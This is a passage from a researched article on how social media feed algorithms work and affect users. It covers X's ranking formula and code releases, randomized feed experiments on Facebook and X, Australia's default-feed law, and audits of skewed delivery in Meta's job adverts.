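The drop from 13.5 to 5 is hard to interpret because the two weights multiply the predictions of different models. According to a comment in the 2026 code, each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often it happens.

News links do poorly under the same formula. Opening a link has a weight of 0.2, so a story that 10 per cent of viewers open earns 0.02 points from those clicks, as much as it would from a 0.4 per cent chance of a reply. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026) describes a dispute about this between Bier and the election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver pointed to a *New York Times* report on Iran that had collected 94 likes and 33 reposts in 45 minutes, although the newspaper's account has 53 million followers. Bier answered that the article was behind a paywall and that content of value to only 0.1 per cent of users would naturally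 rank lower. A personalised feed ought to be able to find the newspaper's subscribers, though Bier's argument would be a good one if everyone saw the same feed.

Many users believe that X also deliberately penalises links. Bier says the company fixed this in 2025. In a small test, Philippe Lemoine also found evidence of an explicit penalty that ended in the spring or summer of that year. Links continued to do badly afterwards, as one would expect if people leave the site to read them instead of staying to argue.

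### A model trained on engagement histories

The feed that Epstein's participants used in 2024 ran on an older model. On 10 January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish the code of a new one, and X did so on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X says that a component called Thunder supplies posts from accounts the viewer follows, while Phoenix, a transformer built on code from the Grok-1 language model, finds posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Phoenix then predicts how likely the viewer is to have each possible reaction to each post.

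Phoenix predicts how a person will react to a post from their history of engagement, rather than from features chosen by engineers. It learns which reactions tend to come next from millions of such histories. Suppose someone has recently replied twice to the same senator. If people in the training data who replied twice to a politician often replied a third time, the model will predict a reply to the senator's next post.

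X says it has also removed most hand-written rules. But it kept the weighted sum, so people at the company still choose how much a reply counts.

Learning from recent histories may also make a feed change abruptly. thezvi quotes a user who saw one or two posts about penguins and liked a picture, after which penguins filled about 80 per cent of the feed. The figure is one person's estimate, and other people may have been posting more about penguins that day. But thezvi also thinks the new system responds much faster to engagement than the old one did.

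Such a model is also harder for outsiders to inspect. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, called the 2026 code less transparent than it first appears. He said earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's own posts. A similar preference in a trained transformer would be spread over millions of numbers and would not appear in any line of code. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who described the January release as "redacted" and doubted that anyone could use it for an audit.

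Musk had promised updates every four weeks, but the next major one came on 15 May, nearly four months later, according to a walkthrough by nisalrenuja (2026). It added more sources of candidates, including adverts and topics, and kept the same ranking method. The 13 August release was far more useful. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, explained in the report relayed by Slashdot that it contained filters and a ranker that people can run themselves, as well as the weights.

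An auditor could now, in principle, change one input and see how the score changes. But Narayanan's comment on the 2023 release still applies. He argued that data matter much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. X has not published its users' histories, and doing so would violate their privacy. Published code also can't show whether the live system matches it. Musk promised in July to let outside reviewers check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

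### The missing data on mutual follows

During the first half of 2026, many users complained that posts by people they followed had nearly vanished from "For You". A few counted. The figures below all come from thezvi's post:

| Date | Whose feed | Share of posts from followed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Twitter's own claim | about 50% |
| February 2026 | Jonathan Stray, a researcher | 16% |
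| February 2026 | Two people he asked | 5% and 11% |
| April 2026 | thezvi | 27% |
| July 2026 | thezvi | 37% |

These numbers are too few to establish a trend. The three people who counted in February got results that differed by a factor of three, so the rise from Stray's 16 per cent to thezvi's 27 may only reflect the two people's different habits. Stray's feed in 2023 might also have been far from Twitter's claimed figure. The comparison between April and July is better because it concerns one person. If the April count was about as large as July's 300 items, and if each item were an independent draw, chance would produce a ten-point gap only about once in a hundred tries. But posts in one feed are not independent, and thezvi's behaviour may have changed between the counts.

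On 13 July Bier announced what he called a small tweak to show people's posts on X more often to their "mutuals", users who follow each other. "We noticed this data was missing from the algo," he wrote. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), he said the missing data had made friends appear less often in people's replies, so the reply section felt like a "battleground" full of strangers.

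An invented example shows how much one missing fact can matter. Say that people reply to 2 per cent of the posts they see from mutuals and 0.4 per cent of other posts, and that mutuals write a tenth of the candidates. A model that can't tell the two groups apart will, at worst, predict the average for both:

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.0056

With a reply weight of 5, every friend's post loses 0.072 points and every other post gains 0.008. The loss per post is nine times the gain because there are far fewer posts from friends. In practice, the model could partly make up for not knowing who a user's friends are, since frequent replies to one person suggest a friendship. This would work least well for friends whose posts the user reads but seldom answers.

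As with the failure of Facebook's demotions, the company had the right information, in this case who followed whom, but the ranking did not use it. Bier did not say how long the data had been missing or why. The drive to remove hand-engineered features is a plausible cause, because engineers used to add facts like "these two people follow each other" by hand. If so, the 15-point bonus in the August code is a hand-written rule that partly restores what the redesign removed.

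Users noticed the fix at once. One told her followers that people she followed now made up 90 per cent of her feed, and others said that they saw only mutuals and missed the occasional popular post from elsewhere. thezvi's count was lower, at 37 per cent, and the users who wrote about the change were presumably those whose feeds changed most. Authors with many mutuals would have seen their reach suddenly rise, while those who relied on strangers would have seen it fall.

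X has also made this sort of comparison harder to repeat. The "Following" feed can now sort posts by popularity, and thezvi notes that users have to select chronological order themselves. An auditor who uses "Following" as the baseline without checking this setting may be comparing two ranked feeds.

### Labels for reply bait

X has kept adjusting the formula. In October Musk announced two changes that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. The most detailed account of later versions comes from Peter Mick, who reads each code release with the help of an AI model. His *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from early December, describes labels that X's language model, Grok, assigns to posts that push people to reply, share or click. If a post has the label for replies, its predicted replies no longer count towards its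 rank.

Without points for replies, post B's score under the August weights would fall from 0.155 to 0.005, far below post A's 0.060. X may not apply the rule yet. Mick found that the system looks up the labels for the top 200 candidates, but the last switch is missing from the public code, and he only suspects that it is on.

The labels address the right problem by separating replies that a post baited people into writing from replies that people wrote unprompted. But a sincere request for advice also prompts replies, and if Grok labels it as bait, its author loses almost all the score that those replies would have brought. Because the label depends on the post rather than the replies, it also does nothing about a politician who provokes furious replies without asking for any.

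Mick lists another measure that X has built but not switched on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 per cent if the post gets more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity". This proxy label is as rough as the ones it would correct, because people also repost and click on flood warnings and good journalism.

The weight of "not interested" also changed, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, which Mick presents as a harsher penalty. But the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty measured in likes fell from 86 to 79, although it rose in the latest update.

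### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform could ask people what they want to see and rank by their answers, instead of trying to interpret replies correctly. Milli and colleagues tried this with the tweets from their audit. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then picked the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

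They were also more one-sided. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents, including their attacks on the reader's side. Hostility towards those opponents did not fall, evidently because readers were content to keep seeing it.

Part of this trade-off was avoidable. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feeds satisfied participants' wishes just as well, contained much less divisive material, and no longer shut out political opponents. The experiment had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had selected. A platform would have thousands, which might include more civil posts from opponents. Milli and her co-authors suggest using survey answers to interpret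 engagement data, not to replace it.

Asking about values avoids the need to ask about every post. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used a language model to label how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values. A post's score is in essence

score(i) = Σᵥ wᵥ × eᵥ(i)

where eᵥ(i) is the strength of value v in post i and wᵥ is the weight the user gives that value, which can be negative. In an invented case, someone sets caring to 1 and dominance to −1. An appeal for blood donors that rates 0.8 for caring scores 0.8, and a gloating post that rates 0.6 for dominance scores −0.6, however many people are likely to answer it.

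The researchers tested this on people's own X feeds in two experiments. In the first, 141 participants answered a questionnaire that determined the weights. In the second, 250 participants set the weights themselves and watched their feeds change. Each person then saw the re-ranked feed and X's own order, unlabelled, and had to say which was which. People could tell them apart, though this became harder as they adjusted more values at once, until the difficulty levelled off.

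Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared 188 re-ranked feeds with X's ranking and found almost no relation between the old and new orders. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists put every pair of posts in the same order, −1 if they reverse every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.06, which means that the two rankings agreed on about 53 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

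The recognition test shows that the weights do what users intended, but not that people would be happier with the feed after a month or would keep opening the app. The method also depends on the language model's labels, and the model could easily mislabel a sarcastic post. Epstein, who also worked on this study, warned in Stanford HAI's account that feeds built on stated values might do little more than echo people's tastes.

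Some evidence suggests that people choose better news for others than they click on themselves. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with unreliable sources. Each arranged a news feed for an invented person. They rated the results as more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement, and the sources were more reliable according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The researchers had excluded four people whose behaviour already matched their wishes, so the study can't show how common the gap between the two is. Participants were also rating feeds they had made themselves, on behalf of an invented person.

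None of these experiments ran long enough for authors to adapt to the ranking, as parties and publishers adapted to Facebook's. A longer trial is easier on Bluesky, a rival network that lets users install feeds made by outsiders. In September 2026 Stray and Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, released a feed called MySky, which lets people see how it ranks posts and change the settings. DiResta and Kramer (2026) say in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that anyone with a Bluesky account can use it.

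## Experiments that switch the feed algorithm on or off

Audits of X and YouTube record what a recommender shows people. To measure how it affects them, researchers have to assign feeds at random. The groups then start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference in their opinions most likely comes from the feed.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Guess and colleagues ran the best-known test with Meta during the 2020 American presidential election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). About 23,400 Facebook users and 21,400 Instagram users agreed to take part. From late September to late December, Meta gave a random part of each sample a chronological feed, while the rest kept the ranked one.

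Participants, who were already heavy users, used the platforms less when their feed was chronological instead of ranked. On Facebook, those with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, a reduction of about a fifth (1.37/1.73 = 0.79). On Instagram the reduction was about a tenth.

On both platforms, the chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed. On Facebook, it also contained fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

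After three months, the groups did not differ significantly in their opinions on issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one.

The same project tested two smaller changes on Facebook. One experiment removed reshared posts, which Facebook's own researchers had blamed for spreading misinformation. Participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The other experiment cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

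### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed its ranking during the study, introducing dozens of temporary measures from early November 2020 to limit misinformation about the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter on the website of the journal *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about a quarter after the measures began. People with the ranked feed may therefore have seen less news from untrustworthy sources than usual for more than half of the experiment.

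Suppose, for example, that untrustworthy sources normally supply 4 per cent of both the ranked and the chronological feed, and that emergency measures cut their share of the ranked feed to 3 per cent. An experiment run while those measures were in place would show that switching to the chronological feed raises exposure to such sources by a third, although the same switch would make no difference in an ordinary month.

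Guess and colleagues stood by their results. Their comparison is still valid for the feed Facebook was running that autumn, because the study assigned users to feeds at random. But it's weak evidence that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

The dispute has mixed implications for the finding on attitudes. If the measures widened the gap in untrustworthy content, then even an unusually large gap did not change people's opinions, which makes the result a little more impressive. But the ordinary ranked feed may do harm that the emergency version did not, and an experiment at that time could not have detected it.

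### Two experiments on X in one

Everyone in the 2020 study had been using a ranked feed, so Guess and colleagues could only test the effect of removing it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people start using one.

The researchers could run the experiment without X's help because in 2023 any user could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which was then chronological. The pollster YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76 per cent were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second.

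Some people therefore had to change feeds while others kept theirs, which made four groups. The table gives each group's size and its results at the end.

| Outcome, per cent | Kept chronological (626) | Changed to ranked (580) | Kept ranked (1,918) | Changed to chronological (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities, average score | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Call the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
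| Negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |

Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised their score for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 points. Each person can score 0, a third, two thirds or 1, so this rise is equivalent to about one person in seven moving up a step. Switching also made people 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts.

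Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no comparable effect. No political outcome in the table changed by more than about a point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

In neither direction did the change affect partisanship or affective polarisation. It had no significant effect on people's satisfaction with their lives either.

The people who switched to the ranked feed ended up with views close to those of people who had used it all along. For example, 40.9 per cent had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 41.0 per cent of the long-term users. Seven weeks on the ranked feed appear to have produced this similarity, but people had chosen their original feeds. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, more often white and more likely to have a degree, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

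### How precise the estimates are

The main finding is less firm than the sample of 4,965 suggests, because three quarters of the participants started on the ranked feed and so could not show the effect of switching it on. The effect on Republican priorities comes from the other 1,206. The effect on follows comes from only 556 of those, because the researchers could check follows only for people who shared their account names.

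The 95 per cent confidence intervals are accordingly wide, running from 0.7 to 8.7 points for Republican priorities and from 0.5 to 7.0 for conservative follows. Such an interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

In a sample of this size, an estimated effect on priorities had to reach about 4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 2 points, the experiment would usually have missed it, and any significant rise it found would have been at least twice the true effect. The 4.7-point estimate is therefore better evidence that priorities shifted to the right than of how far they shifted.

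With so many questions in the survey, a few differences could also arise by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. The ranked feed moved the index to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Chance alone would produce a difference that large about four times in a thousand.

The finding that switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect is easier to trust, because that comparison included 3,759 people. The index moved 0.017 standard deviations to the right, and the published figures imply an interval from about −0.03 to +0.06. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, the estimate should have been near −0.12, far outside that range.

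Most participants (85 per cent) said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some also installed a browser extension, which showed 89 per cent of them on the right feed when it ran. Using the other feed makes the two groups more alike, so it would normally shrink an effect, not create one.

Non-compliance could still have hidden an effect of switching off, if people were reluctant to leave the ranked feed, but the overall compliance rate of 85 per cent limits how much. Even if everybody who started on the chronological feed complied, about 80 per cent of those who started on the ranked feed must have done so too. If the other 20 per cent used the wrong feed all the time, 60 per cent of the contrast between the groups would remain. If switching off simply reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would then have been about −0.08, which is still outside the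 interval. This assumes that people reported their behaviour honestly.

Dropouts seem to have had little effect on the results. Of the people who had to change feeds, 22.7 per cent left the study, compared with 20.9 per cent of those who didn't. The researchers found that the conclusions held even under unfavourable assumptions about who had left.

The results appear to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, the feed strengthened existing leanings more than it converted opponents, which would fit with the finding that party loyalty did not change.

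These findings also date from the summer of 2023, before X replaced its ranking model and a year before Musk endorsed Trump. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement. On this view, the most engaging political posts on X at the time happened to be conservative, and the same kind of algorithm could favour another side elsewhere.

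### Follows that outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off has no effect because people keep following the accounts it introduced them to. For example, a hypothetical user follows 50 accounts that post equally often, and 5 of them belong to political activists, so activists supply 10 per cent of her chronological feed. During seven weeks on the ranked feed, she comes across more activists and follows another 5. When she goes back to the chronological feed, she no longer sees posts from strangers, but activists now run 10 of the 55 accounts she follows and supply 18 per cent of the posts.

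An experiment that begins at this point will underestimate what the algorithm has done. Half of the users like her keep the ranked feed and half lose it, but both halves still see the ten activists.

There is evidence for each step of this explanation, but it is weaker for the later steps. Activists wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the ranked feed and 22 per cent in the chronological feed, while news organisations wrote 11 per cent and 27 per cent. People who changed to the ranked feed then followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.32), but did not follow more liberal ones. People who changed to the chronological feed followed much the same kinds of account as those who kept the ranked feed, so there is no sign that they unfollowed the accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

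To see whether the new follows affected later feeds, the researchers used the browser extension, which recorded both of a person's feeds whichever one they were using. After the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts in people's *chronological* feeds was 9 percentage points higher among those who had changed to the ranked feed than among those who had stayed on the chronological one. There was no such difference before the experiment. The interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they resembled the whole sample, fewer than 150 of them had started on the chronological feed.

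There is no direct evidence for the last step, from follows to opinions. Nobody assigned the follows at random, so some people may have changed their minds first and then looked for accounts that agreed with them. Opinions may also last without the follows. Someone persuaded by a few striking posts that an investigation is unfair doesn't necessarily change her mind when the posts stop, whether or not she follows the accounts that posted them. This alone would make switching the algorithm off have less effect than switching it on.

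The two groups of users may also differ. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups comparable in age, education and similar traits, and the contrast remained. But people who choose a chronological feed may have a stronger wish to control what they see, which no survey question measured, and might react differently to the same posts. A direct test would switch the algorithm on and later off for the same people, but nobody in this experiment experienced both changes.

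The University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers works, presents the lasting follows as the explanation for the result in its summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026). The paper itself concludes only that they help to explain it.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether offer some indirect support. Leaving removes the accounts a person follows as well as the ranking. According to Gauthier and colleagues, people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. In 2020, deactivation reduced participants' reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but not by enough to pass the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave also gain time for other things, so losing the accounts they followed may not be the reason for these changes.

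### Moving hostile posts and slanting video recommendations

Switching a whole algorithm changes many things at once. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) tested a single change. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people on X used a browser extension that reordered their ranked feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them down for some participants and up for others.

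People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. Both differences were a little over 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. The change was small, but it came from ten days of rearranging posts that were already in participants' feeds. The experiment was too short to show how long the change would last or whether it would grow.

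*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers built a video site that looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos. Participants chose what to watch from either politically balanced or slanted recommendations, then answered questions on policy. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on their answers.

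Unlike in the YouTube audits with bots, real people decided what to watch in this experiment, and the researchers measured their opinions. The results are good evidence against the idea that a session of slanted recommendations radicalises people, but the exposure was too short to rule out a slow effect over months. The researchers also acknowledge that academic experiments of a practical size can miss small effects.

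### Why the results can all be true

The Facebook and X results conflict much less than the headlines about them did. Both studies took a ranked feed away from people who had long been using one, and neither found a measurable effect on their attitudes. The only new effect in the X study came from people who started on a chronological feed, a group the 2020 Facebook study did not have.

The results also depend on which opinions a study measures. Most Americans decided long ago which party they prefer, but in 2023 many had probably not settled what they thought of a new indictment or of aid to Ukraine. Seven weeks of posts could plausibly change opinions on such issues without changing party loyalty, and a survey mainly about parties would then show no effect.

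X's full algorithm did not change affective polarisation, but Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings by moving only hostile political posts. Their treatment was probably stronger. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, X's ranking made such posts only somewhat more common, whereas a browser extension can push most of them far down the page. X's ranking also brought in more entertainment, which may have offset some of the effect. Finally, Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarisation with partisanship in a single measure, which could have diluted a change in feelings alone.

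All of these experiments left everyone else's feed unchanged, so participants with a chronological feed still read posts that friends had reshared from ranked feeds and posts that publishers had written for ranked feeds. If a whole country switched to chronological feeds, those posts would change too, and the effect could be larger than any of these studies found.

### Australia's choice of default feed

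Australia may be the first country to try something close to this. On 25 November 2026 its Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The law requires online services to reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm. The government plans to use it for a scheme, described in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, that would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. That feed could include personalised recommendations or show only the friends and creators they follow.

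Under the Australian scheme, users would choose their feed in a pop-up box. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said in September that the algorithm would not become opt-in, according to Rintoul, in *Social media laws*. Some early coverage treated the scheme as a return to chronological feeds for everyone, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, described a plan to make algorithms opt-in. The alternative feed would not have to be chronological either. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the scheme determines which accounts supply the posts but does not set their order. A platform might therefore rank posts from followed accounts by popularity, as X's "Following" feed can now do.

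No Australian has the new choice yet. The September draft did not directly address the scheme, according to *Digital duty of care* by the law firm Mallesons, which expected the minister to introduce it through a general power to require "user empowerment tools". Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the law as passed makes such tools mandatory. But the minister still has to issue the rules on which services must offer the choice and how the controls work. According to GeekRadar, the government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider duty and has been consulting on the feed rules. A company that breaches the duty could be fined up to A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

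The experiments that switched the algorithm off are the closest guide to how the change will affect people who already use these platforms. They suggest that users who choose the feed of followed accounts will spend less time on the platform. Hutchinson reports that Meta and other companies say the same. These users' political views will probably change little in the first few months. Their new default feed will contain accounts they found through the old one. It may also have a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources, as it did on Facebook in 2020, although the dispute over the emergency measures makes this less certain.

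New users would choose a feed before the platform's algorithm had influenced whom they follow, so the choice would matter most for them if early exposure has lasting effects. The only experimental support comes from the 1,206 people on X who started the study on the chronological feed, and they were already regular users. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the study does not show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform.

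The government emphasises harm to children, for example from material that encourages eating disorders, and political influence is not the law's main target. An analysis of the September draft by UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, found little to suggest that the duty would extend in practice to risks to elections or democracy. None of these experiments tested for harm to children. The closest result is that switching feeds on X did not affect adults' life satisfaction.

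The experiments also provide little evidence of how many Australians will switch off algorithmic feeds when prompted, because researchers assigned the feeds and paid people to keep them, while Australians will choose. About a quarter of the participants on X had already chosen the chronological feed without a pop-up, but they were frequent users of one platform. GeekRadar also stresses the difference between offering a chronological tab and making it the default. An app can offer a good "Following" tab and still return people to recommendations at every visit. In Europe, users already have a right to leave personalised feeds, but platforms don't have to mention it, according to The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds*. The Australian plan called for recurring prompts.

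If few people opt out of the ranked feed, publishers and parties will keep writing for it, and people who opt out will still see those posts from the publishers and parties they follow. If many opt out, accounts will depend more on their existing followers and less on strangers' reactions. That would weaken the reward for provoking strangers, but would also make it harder for new authors to find an audience.

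## Meta's advertising system: learning from conversions who sees an advert

Meta selects the adverts in a Facebook or Instagram feed separately from the posts around them. Whenever it has room for an advert, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach the user. The result depends on the advertisers' bids and on a prediction of how the user will respond. The predicted response is often a conversion, such as a purchase or a job application, which may take place on the advertiser's website.

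### How the auction picks an advert

The advertiser supplies the advert, says who may see it and sets a budget. It also picks a goal, such as reaching as many people or getting as many applications as possible. Meta's developer guide, *Bidding*, treats this goal as separate from the event the advertiser pays for. A shop can therefore ask for sales but pay for each impression, meaning each time its advert appears on a screen.

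Meta generally works out the individual bids itself from the budget. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides each auction:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants. The quality score is Meta's estimate of how good the advert's text and images are. The advert with the highest total value wins. Advertisers don't see any of these three numbers.

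In an invented example, a hospital and a haulage firm both advertise jobs to all adults in a city. Each bids $5 for a click, and both adverts have a quality score of 0.01. Meta's predictions differ only slightly:

| Advert | Predicted click rate, average woman | Total value | Predicted click rate, average man | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1.1% | 0.065 | 1.0% | 0.060 |
| Haulage firm | 1.0% | 0.060 | 1.1% | 0.065 |

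If Meta made the same prediction for every woman and the same one for every man, the hospital would win every auction for a woman and lose every auction for a man. Real predictions vary from person to person. If the gap between the two adverts' rates varies around its average for each sex with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the hospital wins 69 per cent of the auctions for women and 31 per cent for men. With equal numbers of both online, its advert reaches more than two women for every man, although women are only a tenth more likely to click on it and neither employer asked for this imbalance.

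The haulage firm could reach more women by bidding more, but it would have to offer over $5.50 for the average woman. A system trying to get the most clicks from a fixed budget will usually buy cheaper clicks instead. Women who never see the haulage advert can't respond to it, so the log will contain few responses from women that could correct the prediction.

### Identical settings, different audiences

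In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues were the first to show by experiment that Facebook's delivery system creates such differences. They bought hundreds of adverts for just over $8,500 and compared the audiences.

Ali and colleagues first tested how an advert's budget affects who sees it. The same advert, targeted at the same people, reached an audience that was over 55 per cent men on the lowest daily budgets (from $1) and under 45 per cent men on the highest (up to $50). This is probably because advertisers compete harder to reach women, so a campaign with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them. Budget could have this effect even if Meta made no predictions about the advert. In their other tests, they therefore ran the adverts they were comparing at the same time, with the same budget and targeting.

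On average, the audience for a bodybuilding advert was over 75 per cent men, and the audience for a cosmetics advert was over 90 per cent women. When the researchers stripped both adverts down to a link and a blank picture, the difference shrank to 48 per cent men for bodybuilding and 40 per cent for cosmetics. Adding back the text and headline made little difference, but adding the picture restored almost the whole gap. When the researchers swapped the pictures in the middle of a campaign, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so Facebook was probably not reacting to how users responded to the adverts.

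To check this, Ali and colleagues made pictures 98 per cent transparent. People saw a white square, but the image data was still in the file. Among all American users, the audience was about 60 per cent men for invisible pictures with stereotypically male subjects and about 45 per cent men for those with female subjects. The visible versions drew similar audiences. Users could not have responded to pictures they couldn't see, which strongly suggests that Facebook's software had classified the images and chosen an audience accordingly.

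A feedback loop can therefore affect an advert that has no history of its own. If mostly men clicked on earlier adverts with pictures of gyms, a new advert with such a picture will start with a mostly male audience, whatever it is selling.

The researchers next advertised 11 kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. Facebook reports the gender of an advert's audience but not its race, so they used public voter records from North Carolina. They uploaded white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, and inferred the racial mix from the regions where the advert appeared. (About 10 per cent of deliveries fell outside these regions.)

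The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent female, and the audience for taxi driver jobs was 75 per cent Black. The audiences for housing adverts differed little by gender, but their Black share ranged from 51 to over 72 per cent. Other advertisers' bids can't explain the gaps between the job adverts, because these were all competing for the same people at the same time.

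Before the audit, Facebook said that the US housing department had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a role in discrimination. In court it called advertisers "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The audit is hard to reconcile with that description, because the advertiser's choices were identical.

Ali and colleagues do not regard every uneven audience as a fault. The audience for an advert for a list of country albums was 80 per cent white, compared with 13 per cent for one for hip-hop albums, and many people would call that good matching. They also acknowledge that their lumber adverts may not be typical. Still, a system that shows a job advert mostly to men because of its picture is matching people to jobs as it matches them to music, and a wrong guess about a job does much more harm.

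### Jobs that require the same qualifications

A platform could defend these results by arguing that more men than women have the experience to be lumberjacks. American law allows advertisers to favour people who are qualified for a job, so the defence matters. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed an audit to test it. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that needed similar qualifications, at companies or in trades with very different shares of women:

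| Job | Mostly male workforce | Share of women | Workforce with more women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | 2% | Instacart | over 50% |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | 19% of all staff | Netflix | 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | 17.9% at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers | 62% at jewellers |

The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021, with the same audience for both adverts. If delivery depended only on who was qualified and online, the two adverts would reach the same proportion of women. On Facebook the proportions differed significantly in all nine trials, in line with the gender balance of the existing workforces. Facebook showed the Domino's job to relatively more men than the Instacart job, even though the two jobs required the same qualifications.

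On LinkedIn only one trial out of nine passed the threshold for significance, and only just. Even a neutral system would produce at least one such result in nine trials about 37 per cent of the time. But the LinkedIn trials were also small. In one of them, LinkedIn showed the Instacart advert to 232 women and 194 men, and the Domino's advert to 233 women and 241 men, leaving out people whose gender the researchers couldn't infer. That is 54.5 per cent women against 49.2. The test statistic is

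Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

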